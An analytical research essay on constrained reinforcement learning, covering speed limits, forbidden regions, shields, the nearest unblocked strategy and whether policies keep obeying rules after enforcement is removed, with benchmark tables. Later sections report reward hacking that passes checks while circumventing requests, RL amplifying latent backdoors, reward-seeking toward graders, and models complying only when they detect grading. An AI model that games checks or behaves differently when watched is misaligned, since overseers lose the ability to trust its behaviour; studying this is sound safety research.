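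Four cases cover the combinations. HalfCheetah's speed limit in Safety-Gymnasium is about 3.21, half the top speed it reached in unconstrained training, so we can take 6.4 as its top speed. The other robot drives toward a goal 4 meters away.

| Rule | Restricts | Best policy without the rule | Reward lost by obeying | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 3.21 | an amount | runs at 6.4 | about half | binding |
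| Speed limit of 10 | an amount | runs at 6.4 | none | slack |
| Hazard halfway to the goal | a region | drives through it | the cost of a detour | binding |
| Hazard behind the starting point | a region | drives straight to the goal | none | slack |

The higher speed limit restricts an amount, and the hazard behind the robot rules out a region. Both constraints are slack, so a reward-maximizing policy gains no reward by violating either.

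Of the two binding rules, the speed limit reduces performance far more in this example than the forbidden region does. If the hazard in the way has a radius of half a meter, the shortest route around it is 4.13 meters, only 3 percent longer than the straight line. Doubling the radius makes the route 4.51 meters, 13 percent longer than the straight line. But a forbidden region that blocks every short route could reduce performance more than a speed limit does.

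A rule can also start or stop being binding without any change in its wording. If the goal moves behind the robot, the harmless hazard is now in the way. If a better training algorithm gets HalfCheetah to run at 12, the limit of 10 becomes binding. In the benchmarks this happens all the time, because the simulator shuffles the layout for every episode and moves the goal after each arrival. A single cost limit covers both hazards that block a useful route and hazards that no efficient robot would go near, so it can be binding even if entering most of the hazards would never increase the reward.

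### Zero tolerance

A true ban sets the cost limit to zero, so every compliant policy has a cost of exactly zero and is at the limit. A cost close to a positive limit is at least weak evidence that the constraint is binding, but a cost of zero under a zero limit is no evidence at all, because a compliant robot has zero cost whether the hazard is in its way or behind it.

A ban on entering a region is binding only if entry would increase the reward. One test is to loosen the limit slightly and see whether the best reward rises, which amounts to estimating the shadow price at a limit of zero. On CarGoal1, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent gained about 0.8 of reward per unit from its first five units of budget, which suggests that a complete ban would be binding on that task.

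In experiments by Ji and colleagues, unconstrained PPO, which trains on reward alone, had a cost of 1.8 times the limit on AntGoal1, where a legged robot must reach goals, and 6.1 and 7.6 times the limit on two button-pressing tasks. These figures may include avoidable violations, because a policy trained this way has no incentive to avoid hazards and may cross one even when an equally good route avoids it.

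Comparing rewards is better, but weak training can distort the result. On AntGoal1, six of Ji and colleagues' eight constrained algorithms met the limit, and the best of these earned 29 percent of the unconstrained reward. The safety constraint can't account for all of the lost reward. Another of the eight had a higher safety cost than unconstrained PPO but earned only 47 percent of PPO's reward, so at least that algorithm was far below the frontier.

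Violations that remain under a zero limit may also come from the training method, even where entering the forbidden region wouldn't increase reward. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained two standard algorithms, CPO and a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, on Safety Gym tasks. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to 0.5. With a limit of zero, both algorithms kept violating the rule after training had converged. They then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. At −1, CPO reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, while the multiplier method behaved much as it had at zero.

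### Paths along the edge

The shortest route around a hazard circle runs along its edge. A robot that moves perfectly can take this route safely, but one that sometimes slips will occasionally end up inside the circle.

The lava grid in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* has this problem. On slippery tiles, the agent has a 0.1 chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Before training, the software calculates the risk of each move, which is the chance of ever falling in if the agent makes that move and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks any move whose risk is above a threshold. If every move is above it, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

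At the experiment's thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the constraint keeps the agent some distance from the lava. Suppose that all the tiles tilt toward the lava and that the agent retreats after each slip. A move right next to the lava has a risk of at least 0.1. One row farther away, the agent has to slip twice in a row to reach the lava, so the risk is roughly 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With another row in between, it is roughly 0.001.

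Both shields mostly kept the agent out of the lava, and it earned high rewards early in training. The agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, even though it lost a point each time.

Discounting may be part of the reason. Suppose the route along the lava takes 20 steps, a safer route takes 24, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1 percent. The goal is then worth about 0.818 by the short route and 0.786 by the long one. If the short route has a 1 percent chance of ending in the lava halfway along, its expected value is still higher, at about 0.80, and it remains the better choice up to a risk of about 1.9 percent. Reward can therefore favor going near the lava even though it never favors falling in. A designer who wants to know how strongly reward pushes against a ban should consider both the forbidden region and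 the area near it.

One remedy is to impose a cost before the robot reaches the hazard. He et al. tried adding a cost to every step that brings the robot closer to the nearest hazard, equal to how much closer it gets. CPO quickly stopped violating the rule but earned much less reward, while the multiplier method ended with almost no violations and a good reward. They then automated the search for a better cost function. Their program started with 50 small neural networks, trained agents with each one as an extra source of cost, kept the best tenth and randomly changed them to produce the next round. With the cost function it found, policies reached zero violations in every environment tested, at comparable reward. The extra cost acts as a buffer around the hazard, which reduces the incentive to run along its edge.

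### The nearest unblocked strategy

A hazard circle has an exact edge, so a robot just outside it has done all that the designer asked. Most real prohibitions describe the harm less precisely, which can lead to a problem that AI safety researchers call the *nearest unblocked strategy*. A system that can't take its preferred action chooses the most similar one that the ban doesn't cover, which may be just as harmful. In a standard example, a system with the goal of making people happy gives them heroin. When its designers ban heroin, it switches to another drug with much the same effect.

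The argument assumes that the system searches for whatever scores best, so a ban on its top choice leaves others that score well for the same reason. Designers also tend to add bans after seeing unwanted behavior, which the system probably attempted because it scored well. The argument applies to binding constraints, which rule out something the system would otherwise choose, but not to slack ones. If drugging people earns the system nothing, a ban on heroin gives it no reason to look for a substitute.

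The domain must also be too complicated for designers to list every harmful act similar to the banned one. Tic-tac-toe is too simple for a ban on playing in the center to leave a loophole, because a designer can check all the other squares. In chemistry, a ban on one compound leaves a vast number of others, and the boundary between poisonous and harmless substances is extremely intricate, even though people have a single word for each side.

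Finally, the designers must lack a complete definition of what they want. A chess program has a complete test for a won game, so banning one of its moves can't lead it to count a loss as a win. No comparable test exists for human happiness. If one did, designers could replace the whole list of bans with a single instruction to avoid bad outcomes.

People respond to laws in the same way. De Geest argues that people who want undeserved profits avoid acts that courts easily recognize as harmful and choose similar ones that the law permits. A chief executive who steals $10 million from the company risks prison, but may be able to collect the same amount legally through a complicated bonus formula that is only weakly tied to performance. Courts can't easily tell such a bonus from a useful one, and banning all bonuses would stop the useful ones too.

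An early AI program called Eurisko did something similar in a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to make such swaps slower. According to Douglas Lenat, who created Eurisko, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One loophole let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. The cases of Eurisko and the executive both support the argument's account of what a search does after a ban, but they are weak evidence of how often trained neural networks would do the same.

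One proposed solution is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not do. The system can then use only strategies that people have already approved, which rules out good strategies that nobody has thought of.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested having the system learn from the bans themselves instead. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one, and so on. The designers could instead train the robot to infer from these bans that it shouldn't break any vases. The robot has to make some inferences anyway, since even the ban on breaking white vases has to apply in every room and under any lighting.

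Armstrong left open whether a system given enough examples could infer very different rules, such as one against imprisoning small children, and whether it might learn to manipulate the people who write the bans. One objection, from the original argument, is that human values have too many dimensions for any practical set of examples to cover.

Much depends on which rule is simplest for the system to learn. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a separate rule for each color of vase, so simplicity favors the rule the designers want. But if people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than "do what the people want", and simplicity would then favor the wrong rule.

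A learned boundary will be wrong in some places, especially where examples are scarce. Training on reward will tend to move a policy toward those places if entering the forbidden region increases reward, but otherwise gives it no particular push toward them.

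## What it means for a constraint to be internalized

A constraint is internalized if the policy still respects it without enforcement. Whether it does depends on what the policy learned in training and on whether the task's reward favors violations. It can also depend on how enforcement stops. An operator may switch off a shield and leave the policy unchanged, keep training the policy on reward alone, or give it a different task. A policy may respect the constraint after one of these changes and violate it after another.

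### Four claims about compliance

An engineer who reports that a robot has learned to stay out of hazards could be making any of four claims:

1. The robot complies under enforcement, while the penalty, multiplier or shield is still active.
2. It passes the removal test. Testers switch enforcement off, leave the policy unchanged and count its violations.
3. It passes the continued-training test. With enforcement off, training on reward goes on, and testers track violations as the policy changes.
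4. It complies on new tasks, with goals, layouts or instructions that training did not include.

A policy that complies while a constraint is enforced can still fail the removal test, because a filter may be all that prevents violations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes trials of robot policies with and without a filter that slows the robot when a person is nearby. The robots committed no violations with the filter on, but without it the same policies spent 56 percent of the time in an unsafe state and committed a violation in every run. They completed about 80 percent of their tasks either way, so the difference in safety didn't show up in task performance.

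Training with a safety filter may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will be safe without one. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the safety guarantee in such training covers the filtered action, not the policy's own choice, so the filter has to stay on at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains policies to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides, then deploys them with the same filter. Such a policy might be fairly safe alone, but one that drives a car, for example, could also learn to leave the hardest braking to the filter.

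The legged runner can pass the removal test and still fail the continued-training test. If the training program drops the multiplier and freezes the runner's best mix for a limit of 25, the average cost stays at 25 indefinitely, but it climbs if training on reward resumes.

A robot can pass both of those tests if the hazard always lies behind its starting point, because further training on reward will never send it backward, away from the goal. But if the goal is on the far side of the hazard, the robot may drive straight through it.

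Compliance on new tasks doesn't imply the other claims either. A robot trained with a penalty for entering hazards, with the hazards shuffled every episode, may avoid them in new layouts and still learn to cross them if later training rewards only speed.

The result also depends on the kind of further training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after further training. Reinforcement learning on math or code problems barely changed how harmful their responses to unsafe requests were. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, made the responses markedly more harmful.

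### The push after removal

For a binding constraint, we can calculate how hard training pushes against the limit at the moment enforcement ends. Fan and colleagues prove that if their algorithm settles on a policy, the reward gradient there is a multiple of the cost gradient:

g_r = λ g_c

If the reward gradient had any component along directions that leave the cost unchanged, the policy could follow that component to gain reward, so it would not yet have settled. Once the policy has settled, the reward gradient must therefore be a multiple λ of the cost gradient. If the policy also has the highest reward of any nearby policy that satisfies the constraint, λ is the usual Lagrange multiplier and can't be negative.

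While enforcement is active, each update follows g_r − λg_c, which is zero, so the policy stays put. Without the penalty, the update follows g_r alone, which equals λg_c. A small step of size α then changes the cost by approximately

α × ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ = α × λ × ‖g_c‖²

The first step after removal therefore raises cost in proportion to the multiplier.

At a cost limit of 25, the runner's best mix uses the medium policy in a share p = 0.625 of episodes. The reward gradient is 12, the cost gradient is 40 and λ = 0.3. With a step size of 0.001, one step on reward alone raises p by 0.012, which adds 0.144 to the reward and 0.48 to the cost. The formula also gives a cost increase of 0.001 × 0.3 × 1,600 = 0.48. After 32 steps, the runner uses the medium policy in every episode and its cost is 40.

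Suppose the runner can then learn to replace medium with fast. The gradients are now 8 and 60, and the multiplier has dropped to 0.13, but each step still adds 0.48 to the cost because the cost gradient is steeper. After another 125 steps, the runner reaches the fast policy, which has a cost of 100. A lower multiplier slows the erosion only if the cost gradient stays about the same.

Under a slack limit of 100 or more, the multiplier is zero, so removing enforcement changes nothing, though this is exact only at the optimum. A policy that is still improving has some reward gradient left, and following it can raise or lower cost as a side effect. For example, a robot learning to corner faster might clip a hazard next to its path, even though clipping it earns no reward.

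The push also depends on how often the policy already violates the rule. Suppose a policy chooses between a permitted action and a forbidden one, and its single parameter is the log-odds of the forbidden one. If the forbidden action has probability p and earns A more reward than the permitted one, the reward gradient is p(1 − p)A. This is a quarter of A when p is one half, but only about a millionth of A when p is one in a million. The cost gradient shrinks by the same factor, so λ can be large while the push is almost zero.

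### How a rare action becomes common

Developers often train language models with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this round of training. The objective is

maximize over π: E[reward] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Cho and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of text generation, that the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. (They also bound the resulting change in safety by its covariance with these weights.) *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this solution is unique, and traces it to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model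 researchers largely rediscovered.

The formula also works with advantages, as *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives, because subtracting the same baseline from every action's reward only alters the rescaling. For a forbidden action and a permitted alternative, divide one action's formula by the other's. The rescaling cancels, which leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(advantage / β)

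The advantage is the extra reward the forbidden action earns over the permitted one. The table starts from odds of one in a million, with β = 0.1. The second round of training uses the first round's policy as its new reference.

| Advantage | Odds multiplied by | Chance after one round | Chance after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 in a million | 0.02 in a million |
| 0 | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
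| 0.2 | 7.4 | 7 in a million | 55 in a million |
| 1 | about 22,000 | 2.2 percent | 99.8 percent |

If a violation has an advantage of 1, a developer who checks the model after the first round finds a violation in about one case in 46, but after the second round almost every case is a violation. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it measures distance only from the latest reference, so two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05.

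Rarity gives less protection than one might expect, because the advantage needed to overcome it grows only logarithmically. At this β, an action that starts at one in a million needs a total advantage of 1.38 to reach even odds. An action a thousand times rarer needs 2.07, which is only half again as much. Using a toy model of when training selects for reasoning about reward, *Physics of RL* similarly finds that more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability. In actual training runs, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) found that a behavior present in at most 0.2 percent of cases rose to between 40 and 98 percent because it earned more reward.

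The formula describes the best policy under the objective, which a finite training run may never reach. Cho and colleagues used β = 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. At that weight, an advantage of 0.02 would in theory raise the probability of a forbidden action from one in a million to over 99 percent, but in practice training can hardly reinforce an action the model never takes.

### Three reasons a rule can outlast enforcement

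A policy may keep obeying a constraint because violations do not increase its reward, because it never tries them, or because it has learned to treat them as bad. In the odds formula, the first reason concerns the advantage, and the other two concern the starting odds.

If the forbidden action has no advantage, training on reward does not tend to make it more common. This protection ends if the rule becomes binding, for instance because the goal moves or the robot learns a new skill.

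A change of scorer can have the same effect. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models training as a process that keeps or drops copies of an AI system according to how often each action is rewarded in each situation. When people judge the actions, the reward can depend on whether the action was appropriate. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the system finished the task, the action that finishes it is rewarded in every situation. A rule that was slack under human judges can therefore become binding in the sandbox.

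Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model to follow constraints on length, format and vocabulary that a program could check. When Reflection AI rewarded the model only for passing these checks, the model satisfied the constraints while circumventing the user's request. Reflection AI then required a second judge to confirm that the response addressed the request.

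A violation can also spread even if the reward function has no term for it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included another person's suggested answer. Only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate evaluation. Following a wrong suggestion never earned a reward, but following suggestions in general had earned one often enough to reinforce the behavior. So whether training reinforces a violation depends on the whole mix of training situations, including those where the same behavior isn't a violation.

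**The policy never tries it.** Soubki and colleagues track such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a violation that shows up in the model's output, it reads

change in violation rate = Cov(ω, s)

where s is 1 for an output that violates the rule and 0 for any other, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. If no output ever violates the rule, s is always 0, the covariance is zero and the rate can't change, however much a violation would earn.

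Language models give almost every output some probability, so in practice "never" means "too rarely to matter in this run". Each run by Soubki and colleagues had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question, for a total of 12,800 responses. An action with a one-in-a-million chance per response would have had about a 1.3 percent chance of appearing at all during a run.

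More exploration undoes this protection, for example if the developer samples more responses, makes the policy's choices more random, or adds demonstrations that contain the forbidden action. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviors the reward function evaluates. Once a better-rewarded action starts to appear, it can quickly become more common, a pattern that *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls rich-get-richer dynamics. The gradient p(1 − p)A produces this pattern because, for the same A, an action with probability one in a thousand initially gets about a thousand times the push of an action with probability one in a million.

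A shield that blocks every entry into a hazard keeps a policy in this untested state throughout training. If training continues with the shield off, the policy explores the forbidden region for the first time.

**The policy has learned to treat the forbidden region as bad.** In this case, something in the network lowers the probability of any action that leads into the region, in many different situations, even when staying out reduces reward. Long training under a penalty could produce this, particularly if the hazards moved around enough that no fixed route was safe.

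Further training can still weaken a learned aversion, because it changes the weights that store it. This will tend to happen if violating the constraint earns more reward and the policy sometimes violates it, unless something in the later training protects the aversion. The aversion can also fail without further training, if the network doesn't recognize a new case as forbidden.

### Observations that separate the reasons

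Suppose that three robots have each gone a thousand episodes without entering a hazard, and that nothing enforces the rule any longer. The first robot's hazards were never in its way. The second robot's hazard lies on the direct route to the goal, but a shield blocked that route throughout training, so the robot has settled into one fixed detour. The third robot trained under a penalty with shuffled hazards. Three interventions should tell them apart:

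| Intervention | Violation does not pay | Never tries it | Counts it as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a new hazard on the robot's usual path | drives through | drives through | goes around |
| Start the robot inside a hazard | heads for the goal | heads for the goal | leaves by the nearest edge |
| Steer the robot into its original hazards in some episodes, then train on reward | violations stay rare | violations rise quickly | violations rise slowly, if entry pays |

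These are predictions, and a real robot could avoid the region for more than one of these reasons. For example, a policy with a learned aversion will also rarely explore the region, so it has two kinds of protection until something forces it into the region.

With language models, researchers can change what a model has learned about its reward instead of moving a hazard. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. It used synthetic documents to teach each checkpoint that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on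 Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect.

Researchers could use the same method to test a prohibition, by teaching one copy of a model that its grader rewards the forbidden act and another copy that the grader penalizes it, then comparing how often each copy commits the act. A large difference would suggest that compliance depends on violations not being rewarded. If both copies refuse equally often, an aversion to the act is more likely, provided that both have absorbed the documents about the grader.

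Testers can also learn from the course of continued training, not just its end. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If violations rise, such measurements might show whether the violations themselves earn more reward or merely accompany something else that does.

### Values and behavior

Many people would say that a person has internalized a rule only if they hold it as a value. By that standard, someone who doesn't steal because every shop has a guard hasn't internalized the rule against stealing, and neither has someone who has never thought of stealing. Likewise, only a policy that assigns negative value to violating a constraint could have internalized it, and the behavioral tests would measure the wrong thing.

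Different internal causes can produce the same behavior throughout training, so training on behavior alone can't select between them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training, although the post considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. If we know only that a policy did well in training, we don't know which motivation it has, and the motivations could lead to very different behavior later.

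It is less clear what holding a value would mean for a neural network. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing models by the internal computations that influence their actions and that gain or lose influence during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* similarly uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside the model, without claiming that the model feels desires. Either description would let researchers look for a value inside the network as well as in its behavior. Which values a system should have is a separate question, and OpenAI says the beneficial traits it has trained models to show are not meant to settle it.

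A value in this sense would still have to affect behavior somewhere, for instance by leading the policy to give up reward to avoid a violation it has never encountered before. Otherwise, a designer would have no reason to want it. The behavioral definition therefore seems more useful, as long as it always comes with a stated test. "Internalized under the removal test" is a modest claim that someone can check, but if the test is left out, readers may assume a value that nobody has tested for.

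The tests can establish how often a policy violates a rule in the sampled conditions, and how a particular kind of training changes that rate. They can't identify the cause without interventions like those above, and they can easily miss rare violations. A clean record over 1,000 episodes rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only violation rates above about 0.3 percent. A policy that violates the rule once in a thousand episodes has a 37 percent chance of such a record, and one that does so once in a million will almost certainly have one. If both policies pass and a developer then trains them with β = 0.1 and an advantage of 1 for violating the rule, the odds formula predicts violation rates of about 96 percent for the first policy and 2 percent for the second.

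Reflection AI found a similar divergence in conversational quality. It rewrote the sample reasoning used in an early stage of training to be more concise, which left the model's starting score unchanged. Under the same reinforcement learning, the score then rose much faster than it had with the original reasoning. Two models that get similar results on a removal test may likewise differ in how fast they change afterward.

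A removal test also assumes that the policy's behavior doesn't depend on signs that someone is checking. That is reasonable for a simulated robot that can't detect such signs, but less so for a language model. Earlier work cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that reasoning about the grader became more common during the o3 run. If a model complies because its prompt looks like a graded test, deleting the penalty from the training program leaves the reason for its compliance in place, so testers would have to remove the signs of grading too.

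## Speed limits and resource budgets in constrained reinforcement learning

In theory, an optimal policy under a binding limit uses all of it. Trained policies are rarely optimal, so we have to measure how much of the limit they use. Researchers usually report the average reward and the average cost per episode at the end of training.

### Final costs on speed and navigation tasks

*On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for the open-source library OmniSafe, lists such pairs for 16 constrained and four unconstrained algorithms. Six of the tasks limit a body's speed, and in the other eight a robot navigates among hazards. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps, and the constrained ones had the usual limit of 25 units of cost per episode.

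Policies stay within the cost limit more often on the speed tasks than on the navigation tasks, where they have to avoid hazards, though one might expect the reverse. On the speed tasks, 91 of the 96 average costs are within the limit, and 42 are less than half of it. On the navigation tasks, 75 of the 128 are above it. The table gives the costs for seven of the constrained algorithms and for PPO without a constraint. In CarButton1, a wheeled robot has to press buttons.

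| Algorithm | Ant speed | HalfCheetah speed | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 958 | 919 | 56 | 374 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 12.1 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 55.5 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 19.5 | 9.0 | 23.0 | 37.5 |
| CPO | 14.1 | 4.7 | 28.8 | 37.9 |
| FOCOPS | 14.8 | 2.4 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| CUP | 18.3 | 4.3 | 19.0 | 103.2 |
| PPO with Sauté | 16.8 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 51.9 |
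| PPO with early termination | 0.2 | 3.5 | 19.2 | 25.0 |

Single entries in this table are noisy. FOCOPS had an average cost of 31.7 on CarGoal1, with a standard deviation of 93.5. *CRAX* (June 2026) measured how much such scores depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. The 95 percent confidence interval was about ±40 percent of the mean with three seeds and about ±22 percent with five. OmniSafe's sample script uses five. The contrast between 5 violations in 96 results and 75 in 128 is therefore much more reliable than the ranking of any two algorithms.

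Some of the stopping points seem to depend more on the algorithm than on the task. One version of Simmer, which gives the policy its remaining budget as an input and adjusts that budget during training, ended between 16.3 and 17.1 on four different bodies.

### The speed threshold and the cost budget

A speed-limited task has two limits, the speed threshold and the number of steps on which the body may exceed it. HalfCheetah's threshold is 3.21, and its reward on each step is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. FOCOPS earned 2,965 over 1,000 steps, so its average speed must have been at least 2.97, or 92 percent of the threshold. Yet it exceeded the threshold on only 2.4 steps per episode, leaving nearly all of its budget unused.

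Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 6,922 by speeding for most of each episode. But the runs by Moghimi and Ávila Pires showed that 25 fast steps out of 1,000 add very little reward, so FOCOPS would gain little by using the rest of its budget.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced FOCOPS and tested it on six simulated bodies, with each limit set at half the speed of an unconstrained PPO agent after a million steps. The cost was the sum of the agent's speed at each step, rather than the number of steps above a threshold. Any extra cost therefore meant extra distance, so a policy that left budget unused gave up reward.

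| Body | Limit | PPO with a multiplier | TRPO with a multiplier | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 98.8 | 107.8 | 100.3 | 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 151.5 | 164.9 | 150.1 | 152.4 |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 81.3 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 78.1 | 81.3 |

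Of these 24 results, 21 are within 8 percent of the limit, above or below. Zhang and colleagues single out TRPO with a multiplier on HalfCheetah, which exceeded the limit by nearly 9 percent. It earned a reward of 1,622 to FOCOPS's 1,612, a difference well inside the margin of error. On Swimmer, the same method exceeded the limit by about 17 percent and earned a third less than FOCOPS. Overshoots like these look more like poor control of the multiplier than a useful trade of safety for reward.

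The same paper has two tasks in which a robot earns reward for moving along a circle but must stay inside a safe region narrower than the circle, so it can earn more reward by leaving the region. With a limit of 50, all eight results were between 47.9 and 50.4. Robots can therefore come as close to the limit under a rule about where they may go as under a rule about speed.

### Violations that earn nothing

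Reward does not seem to drive the overshoot on navigation tasks. On CarButton1, ten of the 16 constrained algorithms exceeded the limit and still failed at the task, earning rewards between −2.1 and 1.5, while the unconstrained algorithms earned between 17.5 and 22.2.

Unfinished training is a likely cause. *CRAX* trained its policies for 500 million steps, fifty times as many, on its own tasks with the same limit of 25. On the easiest level of its Point Goal task, five of the seven constrained algorithms ended between 24.8 and 25.2, as the boundary theorem predicts. Of the other two, a fixed penalty ended at 10.2 and Sauté at 94. The hazards are denser than in Safety-Gymnasium, so the comparison is imperfect, but harder tasks should have made the limit more difficult to meet.

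Even with long training, speed policies did not use their full budget. On the easiest Humanoid speed task, the two methods that adjust a multiplier ended at costs of 12.0 and 14.3. Episodes there last 2,000 steps, so 25 steps of speeding are worth even less than in Safety-Gymnasium. Too little training therefore doesn't seem to explain why speed policies stay within their limit, though it may explain why many navigation policies miss theirs.

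A policy can also use its whole budget and still be far from the frontier. On a task where a robot pushes a block to a goal, *CRAX* reduced how far each update could change the policy, and the reward of PPO with a multiplier rose from 25 to 81 while its cost went from 24.6 to 24.9. Both policies were at the limit, but the first earned less than a third of the second's reward.

The reward gained by violating a constraint varies widely between navigation tasks. In one recorded episode of Point Goal, the unconstrained robot drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. A robot trained with CRPO, which switches between raising reward and reducing constraint violations, went around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, 6 percent fewer. On the hardest version of the circle task, the unconstrained robot circled outside the permitted area for the whole episode. CRPO's average reward on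 this task was 67, against 127 for the unconstrained policy, so forbidding the region reduced reward by almost half, much as a speed limit does.

On the middle level of Point Goal, unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 30.0 at a cost of 97, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. PPO was evidently far from the best policy, so its reward was not the ceiling. Retraining under several limits avoids relying on the unconstrained reward as a ceiling. *CRAX* did this using PPO with a multiplier at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit by 10 lost much more reward than loosening it by 10 gained, which is consistent with a concave frontier.

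The cost limit may not bind in one task, where a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling. On the easiest level, unconstrained PPO stayed under the limit, with a cost of only 20.2 and a reward of 5,230. A limit that doesn't bind shouldn't lower the reward, yet the seven constrained algorithms earned between 1,847 and 4,848, so the training methods themselves must account for the loss. But SAC, an unconstrained algorithm of another type, exceeded the limit on the same task, so the limit may still bind for a learner that finds different ways of moving.

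### What an average cost leaves out

A final average can hide violations in single episodes or earlier in training. On the Humanoid speed task, the P3O algorithm finished with a cost of 19.3, well within the limit. *CRAX* reports that P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the budget itself.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) reports the share of individual episodes in the last fifth of training that met the limit of 25, and the average reward in those episodes.

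| Task | Algorithm | Episodes within the limit | Reward in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 |
| | SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | CPO | 25.7% | 22.9 |
| | SteinGate | 99.8% | 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | CPO | 77.5% | 47.2 |
| | SteinGate | 99.2% | 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | CPO | 57.8% | 18.2 |
| | SteinGate | 99.7% | 16.8 |

CPO's average cost on PointGoal1 in the OmniSafe results was 28.8, slightly over the limit, but almost three quarters of its late episodes in these runs broke the limit.

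SteinGate adds a check to CPO that determines before each update whether the policy may pursue reward. It divides the cost of each recent episode by the limit and caps the result at 1. It then compares the distribution of these values with a reference that describes acceptable behavior, including how many episodes should have no cost and how many may exceed the limit. It uses the mismatch to calculate an upper bound on the risk. If the bound is low enough, the update raises reward; otherwise it only reduces cost.

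The reference also determines how cautious the policy will be. The default reference is a bell-like curve between zero and the limit, with a mean of two sevenths of the limit, or about 7 units of cost when the limit is 25. A policy that matches it will therefore stay well below the limit. When Chemingui and colleagues tried a stricter curve, with a mean of about 2 units, the robot earned less reward.

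Near-complete compliance reduced the reward by 2 percent and 8 percent on the two circle tasks, but by almost half on the two goal tasks. Layouts probably explain much of this difference. In the goal tasks, hazards and goals move from episode to episode, so a limit that must hold every time has to hold even in the worst layout. The circle tasks barely change between episodes, so meeting the limit every time is closer to meeting it on average. CPO's figures may also overstate its performance, since the quarter of its goal episodes that complied could be the ones with easy layouts.

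Chemingui and colleagues describe a similar pattern under speed limits. CPO's cost swung widely during training and often exceeded the limit, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah. OmniSafe lists final costs for CPO of 14.1 on Ant and 4.7 on HalfCheetah. Both sets of results come from the same implementation of CPO, so a low final cost doesn't mean that the cost was stable during training.

### Budgets that run out

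Many real budgets apply to each episode, not to the average over episodes. A robot stops when its battery is empty, however much charge it had left yesterday. Limits on an AI agent's tokens or tool calls often work the same way. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies budgets that end an episode once the agent exceeds them, and gives a small example in which the best action differs from the one under an average budget.

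The budget is 0.5, and the agent has two options. The safe option always uses 0.5 and then earns a reward of 0.5. The gamble uses either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then earns a reward of 0.8 if the episode is still running.

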